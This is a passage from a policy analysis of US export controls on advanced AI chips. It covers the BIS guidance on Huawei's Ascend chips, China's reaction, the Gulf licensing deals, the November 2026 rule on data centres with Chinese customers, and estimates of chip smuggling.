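Lichtenbaum thinks the Ascend guidance follows the same logic, while Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* calls it the first warning of its kind. Both views have some merit. BIS had already used a public list to establish knowledge, but that list named individual aircraft, and a flight to Moscow is easy to observe. With chips, BIS presumed a violation for a whole class of products because of how companies generally make them.

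### Why BIS thought Ascend chips were unlawful

BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) sets out the argument, which has five steps:

1. The chip is powerful enough to fall under entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List. By common estimates, the Ascend 910C performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That gives it a TPP of about 12,500, roughly four-fifths of an H100's.
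2. Its designers probably used American software or technology, or the factory used equipment based on it. US law therefore covers the chip under the foreign direct product rules, even if Chinese companies designed and made it in China.
3. A US licence was probably necessary when the designer sent the design files to the factory, and again when the factory sent back the finished chips. A licence may also have been necessary because companies on BIS's Entity List were involved.
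4. Unless BIS granted those licences, somebody probably broke US law in designing or making the chip.
5. Anyone who knows this and then buys, uses, services or finances the chip risks violating General Prohibition 10.

BIS named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D in a list that it called illustrative and promised to update. News reports at the time suggested that Huawei was only about to test its first samples of the 910D, so buyers could not yet get that chip. The presumption also covers every other 3A090 chip from a company based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, including chips manufactured elsewhere for such a company.

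Before dealing in one of these chips, a company was supposed to ask its supplier to confirm that the two necessary US authorisations existed, one for sending the production technology from the designer to the factory and one for sending the chip from the factory to the designer or seller. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019 and seems very unlikely to be able to produce either, so for Ascend chips the check mainly discouraged companies from buying. BIS warned that penalties could include prison, fines and the loss of export privileges.

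### Jurisdiction, knowledge and proof

BIS's argument depends on how Huawei's suppliers made each chip, and the evidence is better for some chips than for others. In 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a component made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which uses American equipment and had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of US controls. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes many of Huawei's chips, has also relied on American machines. But if a Chinese factory made an AI chip using only Chinese software and equipment, the second step of the argument would fail, so the presumption weakens as China replaces American tools.

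The diffusion rule gave the foreign direct product rule worldwide reach, and Morrison Foerster notes that this change survived the repeal. That makes it harder to argue that an Ascend chip leaves US jurisdiction when Huawei sells it to a country like Malaysia.

The guidance makes it easier to show that a company knew about a violation, particularly a large data centre company with an export lawyer, but it does less to prove that the violation took place. Lichtenbaum thinks a company may be liable if it cannot show that BIS authorised the chip's production, which in practice would put the burden of proof on the buyer. In a contested case, though, BIS would probably still have to show that US law covered the chip and had been broken. Saying that a violation is "likely" might be enough for a warning, but a criminal conviction would require much stronger proof.

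BIS issues the licences, so it knew whether Huawei and its manufacturers had received any, but it wrote only that a violation was likely "unless such authorization was obtained". US law generally keeps licence information confidential, which may be why BIS was not more definite.

### Two versions of the press release

BIS's press release originally described the guidance in stronger terms than the document itself used. The Japan Times reports that the release's first version said using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" would violate US export controls. Within a week, BIS replaced this with a milder sentence about "the risks of using" advanced Chinese chips, including particular Ascend models.

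This changed almost nothing in law, because a press release cannot widen or narrow General Prohibition 10, and BIS still addressed the guidance to "all persons and companies in the United States and abroad". The new sentence is broader in one respect, since it refers to Chinese chips in general.

The first version also misstated the law. Using an Ascend chip is a violation only if US law covers the chip, somebody has broken that law in connection with it, the user knows this and BIS has not authorised the use. The revised sentence is more accurate, and it may give a defendant a slightly stronger argument because BIS no longer claims that every use is illegal. But a company deciding whether to buy Ascend chips faced much the same risk as before.

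### Who was at risk?

Suppose a data centre operator in Kuala Lumpur buys, stores and uses 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. General Prohibition 10 covers all three activities. BIS might find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no American assets, but it could put the company on the Entity List and cut off its supply of Nvidia chips. That threat is much more serious for an operator that uses both makes than for one that has bought everything from Huawei.

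An operator that had installed its Ascend chips before 13 May 2025 was also at risk, because it would still be using them. Under the May 2026 guidance, a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia could apparently keep running H100s that a seller had shipped without the necessary licence, but a Malaysian company had no such assurance about its Ascend chips.

BIS promised not to take enforcement action against anyone who obtains a chip solely to find out what an individual chip can do. This would cover a European laboratory that buys one 910C to measure its speed or cut it open, but not if the laboratory then uses the chip to run a language model for another project. The promise also does not clearly cover tests on a whole cluster, although Huawei's larger systems depend on connecting hundreds of chips. It does not mention whoever sold or delivered the chip.

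The prohibition covers a bank in Shenzhen that uses Ascend servers as much as it covers the Malaysian operator. But BIS cannot inspect the bank's server room without China's cooperation, and it would be impractical to put every Chinese organisation that uses Ascend chips on the Entity List because there are so many. Inside China, the guidance mattered more to foreign companies that supplied or worked with these users than to the users themselves.

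It is unclear how far the risk to suppliers extends. According to Lichtenbaum, BIS officials told industry groups that they would see a problem in most activities connected with these chips. They gave two examples:

- exporting a part that another company will build into a server containing one of the chips;
- updating software on a computer with such a chip, if the software supports the chip's use.

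On this view, a Japanese company that sold power supplies to a Chinese server maker could be at risk. Lichtenbaum doubts the legal basis, because the prohibition concerns the item connected with the violation. The Japanese company would not be using or servicing the Ascend chip, and nobody would have made or exported the power supply illegally. His objection seems right for an ordinary part but weaker for software written specifically to make Ascend chips work.

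### China's response

China first responded by accusing the United States of "unilateral bullying", according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Urges BIS to Rescind Guidance Outlining Restrictions on Huawei Ascend Chips* (2025). BIS's change of wording did not satisfy Beijing. On 19 May, a commerce ministry spokesperson said that the substance of the restrictions was the same (CGTN, 2025), which was largely correct as a reading of the law.

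The dispute was more serious because the United States and China had agreed in Geneva earlier that month to cut tariffs on each other's goods. The United States was to lower its tariffs from 145% to 30%, and China was to lower its tariffs to 10%. Fortune (2025) reported that China accused Washington of undermining the agreement.

On 21 May, the ministry threatened the companies that BIS was trying to persuade, warning that any organisation or individual that carried out the American restrictions, or helped to, would risk violating China's anti-foreign sanctions law (Wang, 2025, *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips*). Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025) notes that this law gives Beijing broad discretion to penalise companies for obeying foreign restrictions.

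A German carmaker with a factory in China could therefore face legal risk under both US and Chinese law. It might violate General Prohibition 10 by renting Ascend chips from a Chinese cloud provider, or Chinese law by citing the guidance as its reason for refusing. It would be safer to refuse on grounds of price or performance, a reason neither government could easily disprove.

China also has rules that let it forbid compliance with a particular foreign measure. It issued its first order under them on 2 May 2026, in response to American sanctions on five Chinese refineries, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026). Beijing therefore did not use this power against the Ascend guidance for at least the first year after its release.

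### The Malaysian announcement

Within a week, Malaysia seemed about to test the guidance. On 19 May 2025, the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, helped launch an AI project run by the company Skyvast. She said its first cloud service ran on eight Ascend chips (Developing Telecoms, *Malaysia's MITI says govt not involved in AI project*). Her prepared remarks also included a promise of 3,000 "units" of Huawei's main AI product by 2026 (Taipei Times, 2025). It is unclear whether a unit meant a chip or a server. If it meant an eight-chip server, the plan was for 24,000 chips.

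W.Media's *Malaysia caught in crosshairs of US* (2025) reports that her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei the next day without giving a reason. On 21 May, Malaysia's trade ministry said that the project was not a government initiative and that the country complied with export control laws. It also reaffirmed Malaysia's "sovereign right" to make its own policies, according to The Star's *Malaysian govt not involved in Skyvast-Huawei AI initiatives, Miti clarifies* (2025).

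Kamil (2025), in *Full-Stack AI Infrastructure Not A Government Initiative, Says MITI*, adds that nobody had sold Ascend chips in Malaysia. This is hard to reconcile with Teo's eight chips, unless Huawei had lent them or Skyvast was using chips in another country. The absence of a sale would not necessarily have helped Skyvast, because General Prohibition 10 also covers using and lending an item.

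The guidance may have frightened the Malaysian government into the reversal, as it was already under American pressure over the diversion of Nvidia chips. But the government may only have been correcting a minister who had presented a private project as a national one. If the guidance did have an effect, it worked through publicity, without BIS having to bring a case.

### Training models for Chinese customers

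BIS's policy statement on training concerned American chips that Chinese companies use over a network. BIS had written in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

In the May 2025 statement, which it called an update to its earlier opinions, BIS (2025) did not declare that renting out a chip was an export. It described three related activities that might need a licence if they helped to train a model for a company based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country:

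- sending advanced chips to a data centre that will use them for the training;
- putting chips that a data centre already has to this new use, which BIS treats as a transfer within the country;
- any support from a "U.S. person", which includes American citizens and companies.

There was an important further condition. The person had to know that the model would be used for military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction. (As with General Prohibition 10, being aware of a high probability was enough.)

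For example, the policy statement would not require a licence for a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor to rent 500 H100s to a Shanghai company that was training a model for an online shop. If the operator then learned that the customer was building the model for a Chinese military intelligence agency, it would need a licence to let the work continue on its chips. An American engineer at the site would need a licence to help with the work, and the chips' supplier would need one for further shipments if it also knew about the work.

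The obvious weakness is that data centre operators seldom know what a customer will do with a finished model, and the same model may be useful to both a shop and an army. BIS partly made up for this by warning that it could add foreign companies to the Entity List for training models that "could support" these uses, even if the companies had not violated the regulations. That gave cautious operators a reason to turn away Chinese customers whose work was legal.

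BIS's press release also made the policy statement sound broader than it was. BIS said it was warning about both the training and the "inference" (running a finished model) of Chinese AI models, but the policy statement covers only training.

The November 2026 rule removed much of the uncertainty for large customers. A seller now needs a licence to supply chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, even if it knows of no military purpose. That threshold equals about 760 H100s, so the 500 in Johor would fall below it if the operator had no other such customers. The May 2025 statement therefore still matters for smaller jobs.

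### Red flags for diversion

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists 11 red flags that a buyer may be planning to pass chips on illegally. A seller that notices a red flag cannot avoid a licence requirement by choosing not to ask about it.

Some of the signs would make almost any seller suspicious, such as a large order to someone's home or to a company with almost no online presence. Others take more work to spot. The buyer might share an address with a company on a US restricted list, or refuse to identify its parent company. BIS also wanted sellers to ask whether a data centre had enough power, cooling and space for the chips. This is a good test because 1,000 H100s draw about 700 kilowatts at full load, before counting the rest of the equipment, so a warehouse with a 200-kilowatt connection could not run them.

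The signs based on past purchases are much less useful. BIS treated it as a red flag if a customer had received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls on China began, or had received some before then and many more afterwards. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and demand for AI chips soared, so nearly every serious buyer fits one description or the other.

BIS also wanted sellers to be wary of cloud companies that could not confirm they had no users based in China. Renting chips to a Chinese company was usually legal at the time, so a cloud company could arouse suspicion just by truthfully disclosing an ordinary Chinese customer.

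BIS advised sellers to check when a new customer was founded, who owned it and whether the order suited its business, and to get signed statements about who would use the chips and for what. It advised particular care with data centres that could run at least 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips, enough for about 5,500 of Nvidia's GB300s.

BIS suggested site visits or outside audits to confirm a data centre operator's claims. These are the most useful checks against front companies, whose paperwork may be flawless, but a visit before delivery cannot show where the chips will be a year later. The diffusion rule would have required approved operators to report on their chips twice a year. The guidance let sellers, who lose money whenever they turn a customer away, decide how much checking to do.

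### Enforcement and status in late 2026

BIS does not appear to have publicly penalised anyone for buying or using an Ascend chip. Sohail (2026), in *The U.S. Trade Sanctions Are Harming Everyone Else Except Huawei*, reports that a foreign company was fined millions of dollars in June 2026 for supplying parts to Huawei, but that offence does not depend on the Ascend guidance. Nobody has therefore tested BIS's presumption in a published case. This could mean that the warning deterred foreign buyers, that few of them wanted Ascend chips, or that BIS preferred not to defend its argument before a judge.

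The guidance still seems to be in effect. BIS listed it among its current guidance in October 2025, and there is no sign of a withdrawal since. Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security guidance on application of General Prohibition 10*, a timeline of the policy, records its adoption in May 2025 and no later change. In mid-2026, Baker McKenzie was still advising data centres to follow the policy statement on training.

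BIS also does not seem to have added to its list, which includes only the 910B, 910C and 910D. In September 2025, Huawei announced the Ascend 950 series for release in 2026 and said the chips would perform about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That is a TPP of about 8,000, well above the 4,800 threshold in 3A090, so the presumption covers them even though they are not listed.

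## Bilateral deals and the narrower licence rules that followed

After May 2025, the US government negotiated with two Gulf states over how many American chips each could buy, which guidance on red flags could not determine. In November 2026 it added licence requirements for five other countries and for data centres that rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies.

### The Gulf agreements

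The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had needed licences for advanced chips since 2023, so the Trump administration could bargain with them by offering to grant the licences, without writing a new regulation. It had nothing similar to offer Poland, which would need no licences once the diffusion rule was rescinded.

President Trump toured the Gulf in the same week that BIS abandoned the diffusion rule. On 13 May 2025, Nvidia announced that it would sell 18,000 GB300s to Humain, an AI company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund had just set up, with several hundred thousand more chips to follow over five years. The first batch alone had a TPP of about 1.08 billion, more than the 790 million that the diffusion rule would have allowed Saudi Arabia through 2027. Humain also agreed with AMD to install 500 megawatts of computing capacity.

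Two days later, the American and Emirati presidents announced plans for a 5,000-megawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 would build it, and American companies would run much of it. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. If all the chips were GB300s, one year's imports would have been about 38 times the three-year country allocation. G42's 100,000 chips a year would have exceeded even the 2027 quota for an approved national operator, which was enough for about 84,000.

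In return, the White House said, the Emirates would bring their national security rules closer to those of the United States and protect American technology from diversion. They would also build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. The diffusion rule had similarly required American operators to keep half of their computing power at home, but under this deal a foreign government was to pay for the American data centres.

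Saudi Arabia promised to invest $600 billion in the United States, a figure that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman raised to nearly $1 trillion in November. A general investment pledge like this does nothing to stop chips from being diverted, and it is hard to see why it should earn a country more computing power unless Washington was treating chips as part of a wider trade negotiation.

### Licences actually granted

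The licences came more slowly than the announcements. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia exports to the Emirates, all for American companies' projects and none for G42. Microsoft said the following month that its licences, granted in September, let it ship the equivalent of 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. That is about 19,000 H100s or 5,000 GB300s, measured by TPP.

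The Commerce Department gave G42 and Humain their first large approvals on 19 November 2025. It authorised them to buy up to 35,000 GB300s or the equivalent, which most press reports took to mean 35,000 each. On that reading, each company could buy about 2.7 times what the diffusion rule would have allocated to its whole country. But G42's approval and Microsoft's together covered only about 40,000 GB300s, or 8% of the yearly total in the reported agreement.

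The department made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) cites that phrase as evidence that the administration was applying many of the diffusion rule's security conditions and customer checks after all, one country or licence at a time.

The main change may have been that companies could no longer read the terms before applying. The diffusion rule had published its conditions, down to the windows in server rooms. The Commerce Department did not publish what G42 had promised, so an operator in Oman or Kazakhstan could not tell what it would have to match. But negotiating each deal lets officials ask more of a company with past ties to China than of one without them, and hold back later shipments if the company breaks its word.

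Bargaining also favours governments with something to trade. Kenya had the same allocation as the Emirates under the diffusion rule, but it could not have offered to finance data centres in Texas.

By late 2026, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia faced different US export rules. In July, BIS eased its general export controls on the Emirates but restricted advanced AI chips there to approved companies and organisations. It is unclear how that restriction fits with the November 2026 rule, which restored the older licence requirement for countries in Group D, because BIS had removed the Emirates from that group by August. The July rule did not cover Saudi Arabia, where companies such as Humain still depended on individual licences. The first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus, for a project led by G42 and OpenAI, were due in 2026.

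### A licence for data centres with Chinese customers

The November 2026 rule deals with remote access, which BIS had long treated as outside the export regulations. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that BIS has narrowed that position without reversing it. BIS licenses the movement or new use of the chips that make remote rental possible, but still does not license the rental itself.

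Under a new section of the regulations, § 744.24, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or with an ultimate parent there. BIS calls this a "logical extension" of the headquarters test it already applied to buyers. (The rule refers throughout to "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, following an executive order that changed the government's terminology.)

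Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or 200 GB300s, which is fewer than three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. At 40% of their rated speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the diffusion rule's threshold for controlling a model's weights. But they would take only about four months to perform the 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations needed to train DeepSeek's V3. A cluster at the 12 million TPP threshold is therefore far smaller than a frontier cluster, but still large enough to matter.

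Suppose a data centre operator in Norway orders 5,000 H100s and tells its supplier that it will rent 1,000 of them to a company in Shanghai. The supplier needs a licence, and on a literal reading it needs one for all 5,000, because the test is whether the chips are going to a data centre with such customers, regardless of which chips those customers will use.

If the operator has no Chinese customers when it buys the chips but takes on the Shanghai company a year later, the operator needs a licence for the change of use. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies to whoever has the chips, even if they took no part in the original sale. Companies also cannot use the *de minimis* rule, which normally exempts foreign-made products with a small share of controlled American content.

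An operator that was already renting out the 1,000 chips before 19 November 2026 has 90 days from that date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or it will "face future export restrictions". This wording is clearer about the risk to the operator's next order of chips than about whether the current service is forbidden. Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's statements on the legality of earlier data centre projects with Chinese users "contestable".

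BIS may have been careful because its authority over cloud services is uncertain. Gibson Dunn's *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors*, which discusses the easing of chip sales to China in January 2026, argued that basing chip export conditions on who uses the resulting services "approaches the boundary of BIS's mandate". The House of Representatives passed a bill that month to give BIS explicit power over remote access, but it had not become law when Gibson Dunn wrote. By regulating the chips, BIS relies on a power it clearly has, at least for new shipments. Its authority is less clear when a data centre changes customers and no chips move.

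The rule also leaves renting chips easier than buying them. BIS will consider applications under § 744.24 case by case, but applications to sell H100s to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad face a presumption of denial. Section 744.24 also covers only foreign data centres.

### Linked sites, and what counts towards 12 million

BIS adds up the computing power at "linked data centres", so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by dividing its customers among them. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data so that they operate as one. If an operator rents 400 H100s to Chinese companies at each of two linked sites, the total is about 12.7 million TPP and the licence requirement applies. If the sites run independently, each counts separately at about 6.3 million TPP and stays under the threshold. Morrison Foerster advises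 operators to consider separating the computing power they provide to these customers from the rest.

A Chinese developer could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators without any of them crossing the threshold. That would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips would have to constantly exchange data across the operators' networks. It would work much better for running a finished model, which BIS also wants to restrict, because each site could answer different users' questions.

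Total processing performance measures speed rather than the amount of work done, so the threshold applies unevenly. A supplier can rent out 700 H100s for a year and stay below it, but renting out 1,000 for a week exceeds it, even though the customer gets less than 3% as much computing. BIS could have counted chip-hours, but a supplier would find those hard to predict before a sale.

The rule's introduction refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies", so an operator with two Chinese customers using 500 H100s each may not know whether to add them together. Adding them would be safer. The operator also has to identify the customers behind any resellers, because indirect access counts, and find out who ultimately owns each customer.

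BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, because it did not think they posed the same threat. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, gives TikTok and the Singaporean company Sea as examples. Sea would not seem to need the exemption unless it has a Chinese parent, but TikTok's owner, ByteDance, is based in Beijing. ByteDance also develops large AI models, which can run on the same chips. As with the May 2025 statement on training, the operator would have to know what its customer was using the chips for.

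### Five more countries, except for American companies

Anyone sending advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, no matter who the data centre's customers are. BIS says these five countries, all of which had been in Tier 2, present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

For small orders, the new requirement is stricter than the one it replaced. A university in Singapore now appears to need a licence for a single server, which the diffusion rule's small-order exception would have covered. But the five countries have no cap, so a Malaysian company that gets licences could install more than 50,000 H100s.

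The requirement does not apply to chips for companies headquartered in the United States or with an ultimate parent there. The exporter has to file reports, which are due monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Amazon can import 20,000 H100s into Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian, Japanese or German competitor there would need one. If Amazon then rents more than 12 million TPP to ByteDance for training a language model, it needs a licence like any other company, because the exclusion covers only the five-country requirement.

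The diffusion rule was less generous to American cloud companies than the November 2026 rule. They needed the universal authorization, which carried limits and security conditions, and Japanese or French companies could also apply for it. The later rule drops the limits and, in these five countries, gives companies from allied countries no advantage over local ones. The new exclusion helps small American companies, which had little use for the universal authorization, but it favours Americans over everyone else more openly than the diffusion rule did.

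One security argument for the exclusion is that BIS can inspect an American company's records, fine it and prosecute its managers much more easily than it can with a company that has no assets in the United States. But much the same is true of a Japanese company with a large American business.

The list also affects a country's chip designers. BIS's rules for chip factories require a manufacturer to presume that many advanced chips are intended for data centres unless it can show otherwise. Under the November 2026 rule, the manufacturer has fewer ways to do so when the designer is in a country where AI chips need a licence, so a Singaporean company designing a phone processor may have more trouble getting it made.

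### The old and new designs compared

| | Diffusion rule | Gulf agreements | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a licence | Exporters to any country, with exceptions for Tier 1 buyers and small orders | Exporters to Saudi Arabia, under older rules; in the UAE, BIS restricts chips to approved buyers | Exporters to Group D and the five added countries, and suppliers of foreign data centres with large Chinese customers |
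| What officials measure | Total TPP per country, buyer and approved operator | Chips covered by each approval | TPP provided to companies based in Macau or D:5 countries |
| What earns better treatment | A Tier 1 headquarters, government assurances or approval as an operator | Security commitments and investment in the United States | In the five countries, an American headquarters |
| What security is required | Published standards for computers, buildings, staff and ownership | "Rigorous" requirements, without published details | Checks on customers and their owners, and reports on chips for American companies |
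| What happens to model weights | Licence for closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more | No announced restriction | No licence under 4E091, which BIS removed |

The new rule serves one of the diffusion rule's aims, keeping computing power from Chinese developers, much better than the others, because it depends on who is using the chips. BIS no longer tries to decide where companies train frontier models. An Indian company can build a cluster of any size for Indian customers without telling BIS, and can train a model on it that the diffusion rule would have tried to keep in Tier 1. The security conditions also apply much less widely. An American company in Malaysia no longer has to meet the FedRAMP High standard to import chips in bulk, although stolen model weights would be as useful to a hostile government as they were in January 2025.

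### Early reactions

Within hours of the rule's announcement, two Singapore ministries said in a joint statement that they were studying the details and talking to affected companies and the US government. They added that Singapore did not condone companies using their association with the country to get around other countries' laws. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, said that Singapore would work to secure "trusted access" to AI infrastructure for legitimate businesses, according to *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026).

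Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country was "prepared" and did not want to become a hub for moving American chips to China. Indonesia said it was asking companies how the rule might affect their operations and investment. Three days before the rule, Malaysia's trade ministry had announced that it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips from the country. None of these responses, reported in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026), threatened retaliation or a switch to Chinese suppliers. They sound more cautious than Poland's response to the diffusion rule, perhaps because the accusation was more specific. The rule followed a week of news about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company accused of passing Nvidia chips to Chinese firms, which it denies.

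Data centre companies were still working out what the rule meant. Serene Nah, who runs Digital Realty's Asia-Pacific business, pointed out that it was "still an interim rule". The rule is interim, but it took effect on 19 November. (Ang describes it as a proposal, and Garekar wrote that it would take effect 90 days after publication. The 90 days apply only to existing services for Chinese customers.) Digital Realty rents space to companies that often have their own chips. As an American company, Digital Realty qualifies for the exclusion, but a Singaporean tenant in the same building does not.

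Garekar argues that this will create a two-tier market in Singapore, with strict licensing for local and other non-American operators and an exemption for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. That follows from the rule's terms. She also thinks the crackdown could end Southeast Asia's data centre boom. American companies can still build there, so whether the boom ends depends on how quickly BIS grants licences and how much of the region's demand comes from Chinese customers.

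John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the rule "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen a BIS rule "that was not written by BIS". The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text, which matters for exporters because BIS staff will have to interpret and apply it.

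BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment on the 12 million TPP threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. Companies might also ask BIS to define a recommender system more tightly, or to take the length of a rental into account. The comment period ends 29 days before existing operators need their licences, so BIS will have little time to change the threshold before then.

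### Is a list of five countries a form of sorting?

Since the repeal, BIS has still treated buyers differently depending on where they are, with at least four groups of countries compared with the diffusion rule's three. In most countries, including Poland and India, an ordinary buyer needs no licence. In the five listed countries, a buyer needs one unless it is American. In most of the older Group D countries, even American buyers need one, and BIS applies its strictest review to Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. The Emirates has its own arrangements.

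However, the new sorting requires licences for most purchases by only roughly 25 countries outside the arms-embargoed group, compared with about 150 in Tier 2. BIS previously required licences for every country and then exempted its closest allies. It now lists the countries it distrusts and leaves most others alone, so a government that is not on the list has no reason to feel demoted.

BIS has also given a narrower reason for its choice, the risk of diversion, which officials can investigate and a country can reduce. It had selected Tier 1 partly by whether a country's firms used AI in ways that served American and allied interests, which no government could easily prove. Focusing on diversion comes close to OpenAI's proposal for the middle tier.

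But BIS has again not shown how it applied the test. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticises the rule for giving no country-by-country evidence. Singapore and Malaysia are large trading hubs at the centre of several smuggling investigations, so their inclusion is easier to understand than Brazil's. TikTok had announced a large data centre in Brazil, which may be part of the reason, but a Chinese customer using chips there falls under § 744.24 and does not show that anyone is shipping them to China.

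BIS can also act against individual companies. On 23 November it added seven firms in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List, including three with Megaspeed in their names, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026). Listing individual companies spares honest buyers, but it works only after officials have identified a suspect, and the owners can set up another company. A country-wide licence requirement lets BIS see each order before the chips leave, but it makes every university and bank in the country apply.

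The list can grow quickly, because the commerce secretary can add a country after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS has also warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system. Neither the Emirates nor Saudi Arabia is among the five countries listed. The Emirates made commitments on security and investment, then received licences and later an upgrade in its export status, which suggests how other countries might get better terms. Singapore's talks with Washington about "trusted access" could lead to a similar bargain, because the United States now has a licence requirement there that it could relax.

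## Does licensing third countries keep chips out of China?

The case for licensing chip sales to the whole world in order to keep chips from China has four premises:

1. Chips reach China illegally through other countries.
2. If the United States requires licences for only a few of those countries, smugglers move to others.
3. A worldwide licence requirement leaves them nowhere to go.
4. BIS can check enough buyers for the requirement to make a difference.

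Smuggling through third countries is well documented, but it is less clear that American controls pushed it from one country to another. Even the diffusion rule left smugglers places to buy chips, and BIS has too few people to look closely at many buyers.

### How many chips reach China

The most detailed estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Even the low end of the range is nearly six times what the diffusion rule would have allocated to a Tier 2 country over three years.

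Epoch AI estimated the total number of smuggled chips in two ways. One started with public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which added up to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch reduced that figure to allow for false claims and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. The other multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year. Epoch ran both calculations many times with different inputs and got medians of about 530,000 and 700,000, respectively.

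Both calculations depend heavily on guesses. Epoch AI assumed that between 10% and 80% of diversion is discovered, with a middle value of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 200,000 of the alleged H100 equivalents reached China, the true total would be 250,000 at an 80% discovery rate and 2 million at a 10% rate. Two cases, involving the server maker Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up about nine-tenths of the alleged total.

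*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a middle estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI took many of its assumptions about dealers from CNAS, so the two estimates are not independent.

Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain the gap, but so could ordinary differences in record-keeping. Customs offices often record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are going next, so China could record a server made in Malaysia and sold through Singapore as an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia records it as an export to Singapore.

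Since January 2026, BIS has also been willing to license some sales of Nvidia's H200 directly to China. The think tank IFP (2026) estimated that the policy could allow exports of up to a million chips. An H200 has about the same TPP as an H100, so sales on that scale would exceed Epoch AI's middle estimate of all smuggling through 2025. Stopping smugglers would then matter mainly for newer chips, such as the B200.

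### The prosecutions

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to export $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. One of them, Yih-Shyan Liaw, was a co-founder and director of Super Micro. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* calls it the largest chip smuggling case ever. The indictment alleges that most of the servers went to China, but Epoch AI points out that it explicitly places only $510 million worth there.

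According to the indictment, the company that bought the servers could not store or use them all. An official who had asked where the servers would go and how much electricity the site had might have stopped the sale. The case is good evidence for checking buyers before shipment, which a licence requirement lets BIS do.

The Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) said in November that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. They also cited an eighteen-fold increase in export penalties. This is weaker evidence of progress against chip smuggling, because the largest penalties that BIS describes in its report were for sales of chip design software by Cadence and chipmaking equipment by Applied Materials.

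### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's data centres. The difference of about 50,000 does not prove smuggling, because chips can be in storage, in transit or at a site that nobody counted. Epoch AI included these chips in its table of allegations, but its simulations allow for none of them having gone to China.

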